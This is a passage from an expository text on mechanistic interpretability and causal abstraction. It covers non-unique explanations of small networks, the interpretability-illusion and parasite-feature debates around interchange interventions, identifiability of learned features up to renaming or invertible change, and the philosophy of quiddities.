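We can restrict the map further by forbidding any mixing of neurons. Maxime Méloux and his co-authors did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could enumerate the candidates. Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when the inputs differ, making it the opposite of our function *same*.

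One search for explanations started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that match its variables on every interchange intervention. The other started from the network and looked for parts that still compute XOR when the rest is removed, then labelled each remaining neuron with a logic gate that fits its activations. Each search had two steps that could give more than one answer.

| What might be unique | First XOR network | Average over many small networks |
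|---|---|---|
| The algorithm that fits | Both of the two they tried | 2.7 |
| The neurons that match a given algorithm | 159 matches for the two together | 2.8 |
| The part that computes the task alone | 85 | 52 |
| The labelling of a given part | 536 on average | 2,270 |

Fewer than 2 per cent of the trained networks had exactly one match with an algorithm, and none had exactly one labelled part. Larger networks had more matches and more labelled parts. The median number of matches rose from 8 to 3,700 when the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five.

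However, the very large numbers in the bottom row come from a weak test. In one network that the team describes in full, two of the labellings differ only over a single neuron in the second layer. Its two parents compute NAND (not both inputs are 1) and NOR (neither input is 1). In one labelling the neuron negates the NAND parent, and in the other it is 1 only when both parents are 0. These gates disagree only if NAND is 0 while NOR is 1. No input produces that combination, because both inputs would have to be 1 and 0 at once. An interchange intervention could produce it by copying the NAND value from the run on 1, 1 and the NOR value from the run on 0, 0. The labelling test doesn't include such interventions, so both gates pass.

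The counts for algorithms matter more here because they rest on interchange interventions. Some of the rival algorithms are more alike than they look. For example, we can describe XOR as "at least one, but not both" or as "neither both nor none". In the same network, the matches for these two formulas use the same neurons and differ only in whether a neuron's value counts as a 1 or a 0. But the network also has two different neurons that each pass for "at least one input is 1", and relabelling their values doesn't remove that difference. So two locations pass the test for where the network computes this.

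Networks this small may be unrepresentative. Training one network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, though the decline levelled off after four gates. The team also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 parts of its last few layers that reproduce what those layers do. This suggests size alone doesn't remove the problem, but the team could not enumerate matches with algorithms at that scale.

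Having several competing explanations may not be a problem. Méloux et al. consider the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to help someone predict or control the system, which several explanations can do equally well. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which give the same predictions. Simplicity doesn't seem enough to choose between explanations, since one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject an entirely different one.

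The reply is convincing for an engineer who only wants to change the network's output, because changing either neuron works. It is less convincing when the candidates predict different results for experiments nobody has run, as the two gates above do. It also doesn't support a claim to have found *the* neuron that computes something.

### A direction that borrows its effect

Two neurons that both carry a variable are a case of redundancy. Makelov and colleagues describe something more worrying, a direction that passes the test by combining two others that normally have nothing to do with each other. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input. Given the number x, its three hidden neurons take the values

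h = (x, 0, x),

and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0. Only the third carries x through.

To copy a direction *v* of length 1 from a source run into a base run, a researcher computes

h_new = h_base + ((h_source − h_base) · v) v.

With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Copying h₃ from the source run into the base run gives (1, 0, 5) and the correct output, 5. Copying the direction halfway between the first two neurons, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives the same output. The runs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the part of this difference along v is (2, 2, 0), so the hidden values become (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. But copying both neurons in full gives (5, 0, 1), which leaves the output at 1. The runs differ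 along v only because h₁ differs, and copying v changes the output only because it changes h₂.

Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and looked for it in OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 Small, using the same name-completion task as in the Pythia experiments. Wang and colleagues had already worked out much of how the model does this task. Some components signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components use that signal to predict the other name. A block of 3,072 neurons in layer 8 lies between these two groups of components and seemed to contribute very little.

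The researchers used DAS to find a direction in this block that would carry the signal. For comparison, they searched the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured how much each copy reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100 per cent means the preference is gone on average, and a larger reduction means the model tends to prefer the wrong name.

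| What they copied | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its ineffective part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole block | −8% | 0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its ineffective part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The block turns its 3,072 activations into 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations have no effect on anything later, as with h₁ in the small network. Most of the direction's effect disappears when its component in those dimensions is removed. (For the residual stream, the "ineffective part" is the part that the three main name-picking components do not use.) There was a direction with a stronger effect even after the block's weights were replaced with random ones, and that direction seems unlikely to be part of what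 the model learned.

"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports the same pattern for factual recall. Copying the activation along one direction in an MLP layer could make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the change disappeared when the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output was removed, or when the layer's whole activation was copied. This may explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of layers that don't seem to store it.

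### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". Inputs make activations vary in many directions, and nothing prevents some of this variation from falling in directions that later layers ignore. A good representation may therefore lie partly in these ineffective dimensions, and rejecting every direction that does so would rule out good representations too.

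They try to show this with h₃, the neuron that everyone agrees carries x. Its direction is (0, 0, 1), and removing the part that has no effect on the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Copying along this shortened vector from the run on 5 into the run on 1 gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. So h₃ would itself count as an illusion.

This calculation depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as the formula for copying requires, the output is 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to increase the loss, but here it removes the loss, because (0, 2, 1) is the weighting that produces the output. The suspicious direction then passes the test too, since removing its ineffective part leaves the same line. Without rescaling, the suspicious direction gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the result for h₃. Either way, the test fails to separate the good direction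 from the bad one in this network, which supports Wu and colleagues' wider complaint.

The small network raises a deeper difficulty, which Makelov and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Rotate the hidden layer to the coordinates

y₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2

y₂ = (h₁ − h₂ + 2h₃)/√6

y₃ = (h₁ − h₂ − h₃)/√3.

The output is now √2 y₁ − √3 y₃. On every input, y₁ carries x to the output, y₂ varies without affecting the output, and y₃ is 0. The direction that looked spurious, y₁, now looks genuine, and h₃ now looks spurious because it mixes y₂, which has no effect, with y₃, which never varies. The linear algebra gives no reason to prefer either description. They reply that a similar redescription of GPT-2 would have to mix the block's neurons with the residual stream, which are separate components. That seems a good reason to resist the redescription, but as with the crosswise circuit, the reason depends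 on facts about wiring.

The two sides also read the GPT-2 numbers differently. For Wu and colleagues, a direction that changes 4.2 per cent of answers is a failed search, since DAS on Alpaca reached about 85 per cent even on unfamiliar kinds of input. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share a signal, so one that removes nearly half of the model's preference is important even if it rarely changes the answer alone. (The version published in 2024 also lists Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, as an author.)

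The third row of the GPT-2 table is strong evidence against the alignment. If one direction in the block carried the name's position and everything else in the block were irrelevant to the task, copying the whole block would have the same effect as copying the direction. Instead, copying the whole block slightly strengthened the model's original preference. Wu and colleagues could answer that the block contains two copies of the signal that cancel each other, as in x − x + x. But then an algorithm with a single variable for the signal would leave out half of what happens in the block.

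### Parasite features

The illusion needs one direction that has no effect and another that is normally inactive. Sutter and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the theorem on unrestricted maps, describe a more general case in which the network may use both directions, but for different things.

Suppose a language model correctly writes "is" after "the key" and "are" after "the keys", and some direction in its activations controls whether the verb is singular or plural. Adding a neuron that is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and whose output is connected to nothing, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. An alignment map can still pick out a direction at 45 degrees to both the verb-number direction and the new neuron's axis. Copying the value along that direction from a sentence about a woman into a sentence about a man pushes the verb towards the plural, so the subject's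 gender seems to determine the verb's number. Such a variable has been called a parasite feature.

It consists of a discriminative direction, along which activations separate according to some property of the input, and a steering direction, along which a push changes the output in a predictable way. To see how a linear map joins them, let d and s be an activation's positions along the two directions, and suppose these are perpendicular. Define new coordinates

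c₁ = d

c₂ = s − 5d.

If we copy c₁ from the source and keep c₂ from the base, then converting back gives

s_new = s_base + 5(d_source − d_base).

The map reads a difference along one direction and writes five times that difference along the other. A rotation that copies a single coordinate can't do this, because it reads and writes along the same direction.

Their first theorem states when the trick works for an algorithm with one binary variable. It requires the following.

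1. There is a steering direction with a threshold δ_steer. Whenever s is above δ_steer, the network gives the output that the algorithm gives when its variable is 1, and whenever s is below −δ_steer, the output for 0.
2. There is a discriminative direction with a threshold δ_disc. Inputs for which the variable is 1 have d above δ_disc, and the others have d below −δ_disc.
3. The two directions are not parallel, and ε_gap / ε_spread > (ε_max + δ_steer) / (2δ_disc).

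Here ε_gap is the smallest distance between |s| and the steering threshold on any input, ε_max is the largest |s| on any input, and ε_spread is the largest difference in d between two inputs with the same value of the variable. The inequality ensures that some multiplier is large enough to move every activation across the threshold when the variable changes, but small enough not to move any across when the variable stays the same.

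Suppose d lies between 0.28 and 0.32 when the variable is 1 and between −0.32 and −0.28 when it is 0. Suppose also that s lies between −0.2 and 0.2 on every input and the steering thresholds are 1 and −1. Then ε_gap is 0.8, ε_spread is 0.04 and ε_max is 0.2. With δ_disc at 0.27, the left side of the inequality is 20 and the right side is about 2.2, so a multiplier of 5 works. Copying between two inputs then moves s by at least 2.8, well past a threshold, if the variable differs between them, and by at most 0.2 if it is the same.

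A rotation within this plane could not move s far enough. Sutter and colleagues prove a second theorem for rotations, but it requires the inputs to be much further apart along the discriminative direction, because a rotation can't amplify a difference.

The proof of the first theorem also assumes, beyond the three conditions, that when a copy doesn't push s across a threshold, the network keeps its ordinary answer and that this answer matches the algorithm's. The example of gender and verbs fails this requirement, because "the woman" ordinarily gets a singular verb but the algorithm predicts a plural. The algorithm is therefore not strictly an abstraction of the model, as with the Pythia models that can't do the name task. A parasite is more dangerous when the algorithm gives the right answers.

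### Carrying the one

To find parasites in trained models, Sutter and colleagues used maps only slightly more flexible than those of DAS. They rotated all the activations, applied an invertible linear map to two of the rotated coordinates, and copied one of the two resulting coordinates.

In the verb task, this map worked well in Pythia-1B, and better than a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5B, using it to copy from a sentence with a subject of the other gender multiplied the relative odds of the intended verb form by about 17 in the best layer, compared with about 8 for a rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so plain DAS may be able to find parasites too.

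Nobody would propose that gender determines the number of a verb, so this spurious feature is unlikely to mislead anyone. A carry variable in Llama 3.1 8B could more easily mislead people, because it is a sensible hypothesis and the model gets the sums right. In one example, the base is 27 + 64, which involves a carry, and the source is 18 + 11, which doesn't. Copying the carry variable from the source to the base should therefore change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations could not produce such changes reliably, but the more flexible map could, especially in layer 20. From the score alone, the researchers could have claimed that they had found the carry and that earlier searches had used too narrow a class of maps.

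They moved the activations to points all over the plane that the map had found, each time starting from a randomly chosen sum, and recorded how the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry separate along one diagonal. Along the other diagonal, the answer goes up or down by 10. All the ordinary activations lie between the region where the answer goes up and the region where it goes down, and the answer doesn't change there. For comparison, they made the same kind of plot for a genuine feature, the grammatical number of the subject. Singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs, so the direction that separates the inputs also changes the output.

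The picture for addition gives another reason for doubt. A carry is either 0 or 1, so setting it to 1 should not change a sum that already has a carry. If the region that adds 10 also adds 10 to these sums, as the random choice of starting points suggests, then the steering direction adds 10 rather than setting the carry to 1.

The team also tested whether the same map could use the difference between carrying and not carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10. It could do so for every amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6 per cent accuracy. No method of addition uses a carry to add 7, so success with 10 is very weak evidence that the network adds by carrying.

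Finally, they deleted the plane from the model's activations partway through the sum. This ablation tests whether the network needs the plane, whereas an interchange tests whether changing the plane is enough to change the output. Accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average, give or take 0.13. The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but tiny if this plane holds the carry. Of the 100 possible pairs of final digits, 45 produce a carry, so losing it should have made a large share of the answers wrong.

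However, other researchers have found that when part of a network is deleted, later components sometimes take over its function. Sutter and colleagues therefore treat the result as strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't use the plane. They add that Llama may still encode a carry variable non-linearly.

Their definition of a parasite also has a gap, because it requires the two directions to be causally independent, which they explain only informally. They think it is generally enough that the directions concern unrelated properties of the data, as gender and number do, or that moving along one doesn't affect how the other steers the output. Neither condition is necessary, and the first depends on what a competent model ought to treat as unrelated. So in a task that nobody understands well, it may be unclear whether a feature is a parasite or a surprising discovery.

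### Testing more of the role

Another check is whether an intervention puts the network into a state that it would never reach by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues, distinguishes two kinds of such divergence. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, a divergence is harmless if it only involves dimensions that have no effect, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. The small copying network is a clear case of pernicious divergence, because no input gives it the hidden values (3, 2, 1). But the check can miss a parasite, because a push towards the plural may take the activations for "the man" to a place where those for "the men" normally lie.

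It also matters which effects a researcher tests. Suppose a network solves the four-input task by counting the ones, but also has an idle neuron that records whether A3 and A4 match, and a direction that pushes its answer towards yes or no. A map that links the neuron to this direction will push the answer to yes when the source's second pair match and to no when they differ. B2 should have this effect only when the base's first pair match. When the base's first pair differ, setting B2 to 1 should produce a no.

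With bases and sources drawn at random from the sixteen inputs, the parasite gives the predicted answer whenever B2 doesn't change, which is half the cases, and in half of the remaining cases. Its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is therefore 75 per cent, well above the 50 per cent for coordinates that do nothing. But it is always wrong when B2 changes and the base's first pair differ. Reporting these cases separately would immediately reveal the error. Avoiding it would require a direction whose effect reverses depending on the first pair, and such a direction would already behave much like B2. A carry is easier to imitate because it always adds the same amount.

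Sutter and colleagues point out that even if there were exactly one alignment between a network and an algorithm, it could still be spurious.

More causal evidence, together with some knowledge of the task, exposed the spurious features. Researchers copied whole components as well as directions, moved activations across a plane, tested for effects that no sensible algorithm would have, and deleted the features they had found. Even knowing that gender is irrelevant to a verb's number is largely causal knowledge, since it tells us what should happen to the verb if we change the subject. These cases therefore show that a feature can pass a narrow test of its causal role without having the rest of that role. To argue that causal role isn't enough to make a feature genuine, someone would need to show that two features could share the whole role while only one was genuine, and these cases don't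 show that.

The small copying network is closer to such a case. h₃ carries the input to the output in one set of coordinates and y₁ does in another, and each looks spurious in the coordinates where the other carries the input. We could not choose between them by intervening more on the hidden layer unless we already had a reason to prefer one set of coordinates.

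## What stays undetermined once an abstraction is fixed

Suppose a researcher has dealt with all the rivals and parasites. She knows which neurons carry B1 and which carry B2, and the network matches the neighbour circuit on every interchange intervention. She can still describe her result in several ways, because no experiment can settle whether to write 1 or 0 for "the pair match", or which coordinates to use inside the group of neurons that carries B1. Saying that the abstraction fixes the features "only up to causal structure" is informative only if we know which changes of description the phrase allows, and whether any of them matter.

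### What "up to" means

Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as a set of hypotheses that we can't distinguish using the available interactions with the model. A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if it is the same for every hypothesis in the class and differs between classes. We can then learn which class is right by measuring it, but not which hypothesis within the class. They compare two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Further interventions exposed the parasite features in the same way. Other ambiguities remain whatever interventions we make, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

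Much of the theory comes from causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden causal variables from the data they generate. Suppose the hidden variables are the temperatures of two rooms and the position of a robot. If a method recovers the temperatures up to permutation and rescaling, we get two correct temperatures in unknown units and don't know which belongs to which room. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives a more general form of this,

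Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j)),

where Z* are the true variables, Z are the recovered ones, π is a permutation and each ψ_j is any invertible function of one variable. The thermometers' scales may then be uneven as well as unfamiliar. The robot's position takes two numbers, and a method may recover these only as a block. We then get two numbers that together determine where the robot is, but on a grid that someone may have rotated, stretched or bent.

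These guarantees can be ordered by strength. *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024) proves that recovering each variable up to an affine change (multiplying by a non-zero constant and adding a constant) implies recovering it up to some invertible change. That implies recovery in blocks, because a single variable is a block of size one.

Popular interpretability methods often lack any such guarantee. Sparse autoencoders, for example, represent a network's activations using many learned features, only a few of which are active on any input. *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) says these features are identifiable at best up to permutation, sign and scale, "and in practice not at all". A variant that learns from pairs of inputs is guaranteed to recover variables up to permutation and scaling, but only if they change separately in the data. Joshi and colleagues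 point out that if sentiment and topic always change together, the method won't recover them separately.

### Three changes to the four-input circuit

Two causal models have the same causal structure if we can pair off their variables, and pair off the values of each variable with those of its partner, so that every function in one model becomes the corresponding function in the other.

We can do this by renaming values. Let B1′ = 1 − B1 and B2′ = 1 − B2, so that 1 now means that a pair differ. The circuit becomes

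B1′ = different(A1, A2)

B2′ = different(A3, A4)

C = same(B1′, B2′),

where different(x, y) is 1 if x and y differ and 0 if they match. The rule for C stays the same, because two verdicts agree exactly when their opposites agree. If we rename only B1's values, the rule for C becomes different(B1′, B2). Setting B1 to 1 and setting B1′ to 0 are the same operation on the network. An interchange intervention copies whatever value the other run had, without naming it, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is also the same. Nothing about the network depends on this choice, but the researcher has to write it down. A colleague who follows the instruction "set B1 to 1" with the opposite convention will make the wrong edit.

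We can also exchange B1 with B2, A1 with A3, and A2 with A4, which gives back the original circuit. There are 24 ways to permute the four inputs, and eight of them preserve the neighbour pairing. Another eight turn it into the crosswise pairing, and the remaining eight pair the outer inputs and the inner inputs. So the structure distinguishes the three pairings from each other but doesn't determine which of the two comparisons is B1. (Philosophers have used exchangeable roles of this kind to argue that properties have natures beyond their roles.)

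This exchange can matter. If A1 and A2 are shapes and A3 and A4 are faces, the researcher wants to know whether an edit affects the judgement about shapes or the one about faces. She can easily find out by changing one shape and seeing which block responds, so the ambiguity remains only if she doesn't know which inputs are which.

The third change is to the coordinates inside a block. In the hand-built network of Geiger and colleagues, H1 and H2 together carry B1. We can replace them with their sum p and their difference d = H1 − H2. On inputs of 0 and 1, p alone determines B1, and d equals X1 − X2, so it shows which input is larger. Any other invertible change of coordinates would also give a pair that determines B1, so the abstraction doesn't determine which coordinate inside the pair is "the" equality feature.

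This may matter to a researcher who wants to edit only part of the pair of neurons. Suppose both pairs of inputs match, so H1 and H2 are 0, and she copies p from a run in which p and d are both 1. With d still at 0, both neurons go to 0.5. As when we set both neurons to 1, the network then outputs "no", although the rule for reading B1 implies that the first pair of inputs matches. Copying both neurons avoids the conflict. She can learn from the weights, but not from the circuit, that the next layer uses only the sum.

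### Which changes keep each variable in its block

The examples suggest that changes inside a block are harmless if we always intervene on the whole block. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*. They start with a given division of the low-level variables into blocks and a given constructive abstraction with one high-level variable, or concept, for each block. They also assume that every intervention sets one or more complete blocks to fixed values.

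Now redescribe the low-level variables with any invertible function T. If we translate the interventions too, the two levels still agree, as for every translation. The theorem concerns something stronger. It asks when we can still compute each concept from its own group of new variables, and still set the concept by fixing that group at constant values. Both hold for every constructive abstraction built on the given blocks if and only if

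T = σ ∘ D,

where D applies an invertible function to each block separately and σ then permutes the coordinates. The permutation must be compatible, meaning that it moves each coordinate to a place with the same range of possible values. It may scatter a block's coordinates among those of other blocks, as long as we keep track of them.

These changes are safe because we can undo σ, undo D and then apply the old rule for reading the concept. To show that no other change is safe in general, Zaghw et al. consider an abstraction that discards nothing, in which each concept is the entire content of its block. If this abstraction still holds after T, the content of each old block depends on only one group of new variables. Because T is invertible, that dependence must be invertible too, so T can't have mixed the blocks.

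The counterexample has two binary variables, X1 and X2, each in its own block. The new variables are Y1 = different(X1, X2) and Y2 = X2. This loses no information, because X1 = different(Y1, Y2). The table shows what happens to the new variables when we set X1 to 0.

| X1, X2 before | Y1, Y2 before | X1, X2 after | Y1, Y2 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
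| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the new variables, the intervention copies Y2 into Y1. It doesn't set Y1 to a constant, since Y1 ends at 0 in two rows and at 1 in the others. We also can't give each concept its own new variable, because X1 depends on both Y1 and Y2, and X2 depends on Y2.

The circuit M* relates to the neighbour circuit in the same way, because setting B2 there means making D2 depend on D1. That may be why M* doesn't seem to implement the neighbour circuit. The translation between the two circuits preserves the effects of every intervention, but it doesn't keep B1 and B2 in separate places.

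A change outside the permitted family must break some abstraction, but perhaps not the one a researcher cares about. For example, suppose X1 and X2 are binary variables in one block, X3 and X4 are binary variables in another, and each block's concept is whether its two variables differ. Flipping both X1 and X2 whenever X3 is 1 mixes the blocks but doesn't change whether X1 and X2 differ, so we can read both concepts as before. Zaghw and colleagues count this abstraction as preserved. It seems to survive only in a looser sense, because fixing the old X1 and X2 at 0 and 1 now means fixing the new ones at 0 and 1 or at 1 and 0, depending on X3. But both settings mean "differ", so a researcher interested only in that concept loses nothing and has more freedom to change the variables than the theorem guarantees.

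The theorem takes the blocks as given. If two blocks both pass the tests for B1, it gives no basis for choosing between them, and it doesn't help us detect a parasite. It also assumes that the researcher updates her record of which block carries which concept whenever the description changes. The theorem allows a new description to put B1's block where B2's used to be, but if she keeps the old record, she will edit the wrong variable. The match must also be exact, so nothing follows directly for a block with an IIA of 98 per cent.

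### Moving an edit between networks

Updating the record matters most when we compare separately trained networks, which need not use the same order or coordinates. Zaghw's team tested this with autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it. They generated each ten-number observation from two pairs of hidden numbers, (s1, u1) and (s2, u2), and treated s1 and s2 as the concepts. Each autoencoder compressed an observation into two blocks of two numbers, decoded the blocks separately, and added the results.

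In the experiment, one reference network and ten possible recipients were trained. Only networks with a reconstruction error of at most 0.01 were kept, where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as always guessing the average. The reference network and four of the ten recipients passed. The other six had errors of about 0.1.

To edit s1 in the reference network, the team used labelled examples to learn which block carries s1 and how to read s1 from it. The block also carries u1, so many of its states have the same s1, and the team chose the nearest state with the desired value. They then converted the edited block into a recipient network's coordinates with a map they had fitted by running the same observations through both networks, without using the values of s1 or u1. Finally, they compared the recipient's output with the observation that the true process would have generated if only s1 had changed.

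Across 5,000 edits to each concept, the error was about 0.007 in the reference network and between 0.009 and 0.012 in the recipients. That is close to the networks' ordinary reconstruction error of just under 0.008, so moving the edit added little error. When the team paired a reference block with the wrong recipient block, the fitted map had an error near 1, so the correct pairing was obvious.

The conditions were favourable because the networks' design matched the process that generated the data, and the two concepts were independent of each other, unlike the variables of an algorithm that computes in several steps. The fitted maps were also affine, although the theorem allows any invertible change inside a block. The separately trained networks therefore seem to have differed less than the theory permits.

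### Finding factors without a hypothesis

Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026), in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery*, try to learn the high-level variables from low-level data instead of taking the blocks as given. They assume that low-level variables affect each other only through a smaller number of hidden factors. An in-anchor of a factor is a low-level variable that feeds into only that factor, and an out-anchor depends on only that factor. If each factor has at least one anchor of each kind, the low-level causal graph determines which variables feed into each factor and which depend on it, up to the order in which we list the factors. Other low-level variables may belong to several factors, which a constructive abstraction forbids.

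In the four-input circuit, B1 has no out-anchor, because it affects only C, which B2 also affects. The hand-built network does meet the condition, because H1 and H2 affect the second layer only through their sum p, and the third neuron in that layer depends on p alone. This makes H1 and H2 in-anchors of p, and the third neuron an out-anchor.

Anchors determine how a factor is connected, but not its values. Saulus and colleagues prove that we can apply any invertible function to a factor's values without changing low-level behaviour, provided we adjust the functions into and out of the factor to match. They narrow this to affine changes by also assuming that the two models being compared have the same graph, every factor has an out-anchor, the variables range over the real numbers, and each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The sum p satisfies the last condition. Under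 these assumptions, 2p + 3 would be an equally good choice of factor, but p³ would not.

The changes an abstraction allows to a feature's values limit what researchers can say about the feature's strength. An affine change keeps equal steps between values equal, although it may reverse their direction. An arbitrary invertible change can put the values in any order, so "the feature was more active on this input" would have no fixed meaning.

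In 13 sets of simulations where the theory predicts recovery up to an affine change, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83, where 1 would be perfect. Randomly rotated versions of the true factors scored between 0.64 and 0.70 in the settings where that comparison was reported, so 0.83 is less impressive than it sounds. When the functions into and out of the factors were both non-linear, the correlation fell to 0.63, but a measure that allows for non-linear relations gave 0.70 to 0.79. This agrees with the theory, which in that case predicts recovery only up to an invertible change.

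They also trained five small networks to tell whether a number below a million is divisible by 6, and searched their 96 hidden neurons for three factors. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with whether the number is even. The evidence for divisibility by 3 was weaker, at 0.32 on the non-linear measure, though irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored no more than 0.14. The researchers note that a low score may mean that the network solves the task in some other way. The search accepts only factors with anchors, but this restriction doesn't show that the networks contain such factors. The scores are correlations, so finding out whether the factors control the answer would still require intervening on them.

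### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

If two networks each have a block that corresponds to B1, we can compare them through the circuit, but often nobody has a circuit to start with. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes model stitching as a particularly popular way to compare networks causally. A researcher feeds activations from the early layers of one network through a trained map into the later layers of another, and checks whether the combination still works.

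In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) ask whether two networks run the same algorithm, without identifying the algorithm. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They chose this definition because a single network can have several interpretations, as *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found by enumeration.

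Researchers can't list every implementation, so they make variants of each network by altering components that seem to play no part in the task. They then check whether two variants of one network resemble each other more than they resemble a variant of the other network. They measure resemblance by how well a linear function can convert each set of activations into the other. The score is 0 if a network's own variants are always closer, and 1 if they are closer only half the time, because the two networks then can't be told apart by resemblance.

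Their first test used the task of checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored highly. The average score was 0.43 for pairs with different sorting algorithms, but only 0.01 when one network sorted and the other counted.

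Sun and Toneva next compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the name-completion task. Other researchers had found that GPT-2 Small and Medium use one circuit for it, while Pythia models of all sizes use another. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. Some pairs from different families, such as Pythia-160M and GPT-2 Medium, scored higher than expected, and Sun and Toneva don't know why.

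These results suggest that the method can detect large differences between algorithms. A high score doesn't mean that each feature in one network has a counterpart in the other, because a linear function between whole sets of activations can mix the block for B1 with the block for B2. Sun and Toneva also prove an upper bound on how far two interpretations can differ, and this bound grows with the variety of networks that implement each interpretation. If very different networks can implement the same interpretation, similar activations are weak evidence about whether two networks share it.

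The method also depends on knowing which components don't matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) argues that researchers often leave such assumptions unstated. The assumptions it lists for activation patching include that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching doesn't activate a dormant circuit.

### Settled and open questions

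| Question | How far the evidence settles it | What this assumes |
|---|---|---|
| What copying a whole block does to the output | Fixed | The tested copies cover the cases of interest |
| Which states of a block count as the same value of B1 | Fixed | The block is given, the match is exact, and different values of B1 have different effects |
| What to call B1's values | Fixed up to renaming | The block is given and the match is exact |
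| Which coordinates to use inside a block | Fixed up to any invertible change | Interventions set whole blocks, and the researcher updates the record of which block carries which concept |
| Which comparison is B1 and which is B2 | Fixed up to exchange, and fully fixed once we label the inputs | The network pairs neighbouring inputs |
| How a learned factor connects to low-level variables | Fixed up to the order of the factors | The low-level graph is known and every factor has both kinds of anchor |
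| What values a learned factor takes | Fixed up to an affine change | The models share a graph with out-anchors, the variables are real-valued, and each factor is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant |
| Which of several blocks that pass the tests is B1 | Open | Settling it would require evidence that no other block does the same job |
| Where one block ends and another begins | Open in the theorem of Zaghw and colleagues | The theorem takes the division as given |
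| Whether two networks run the same algorithm | Open, though a score can provide evidence | The variants are representative, the altered components don't matter, and linear resemblance is informative |

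## Whether a feature has a nature beyond its causal role

Every question left open so far concerns causes and effects. Some philosophers think a researcher who answered all of them would still be missing something, because a property also has a nature that its causes and effects don't reveal. Their usual example is electric charge, which is at or near the most basic level that physics describes. A feature in a network is many levels above that, so it isn't obvious that their arguments apply to features.

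### Powers and quiddities

Shoemaker (1980), in *Causality and properties*, proposed that what a property contributes to the powers of things, alone or together with other properties, completely determines which property it is. On this view, a property that made like particles attract each other would not be charge. When one event causes another, the properties of the things involved help to explain why. In Shoemaker's example, a man breaks out in a rash after taking a pill because the pill was penicillin and he was allergic to it. Properties usually work in combination. A knife-shaped thing can cut wood if it is made of steel, but not if it is made of butter.

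*Causal Structuralism* (Hawthorne 2001) compares this view with two others. The three views differ on whether charge could have had another causal role and whether another property could have had charge's role.

| View | Could charge have had another role? | Could another property have had charge's role? |
|---|---|---|
| Neo-Humean | Yes | Yes |
| Double-aspect | No | Yes |
| Causal structuralism | No | No |

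Anyone who answers yes to the second question thinks there is more to charge than its role. Philosophers call this extra element a quiddity. *What a Structuralist Theory of Properties Could Not Be* points out that the double-aspect view needs quiddities too, because two properties with the same role must differ in some other way. Lewis, who held the neo-Humean view, was a quidditist in a strong sense, since he thought two possible worlds could be alike except for which properties fill which roles.

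Shoemaker's main argument against quiddities concerns knowledge. If two properties could give things exactly the same powers, then what we call negative charge might be one property in some electrons and a different property in others. We couldn't tell them apart with any instrument, so we couldn't know that any two electrons share a property. But we do know this, so two properties can't give things exactly the same powers.

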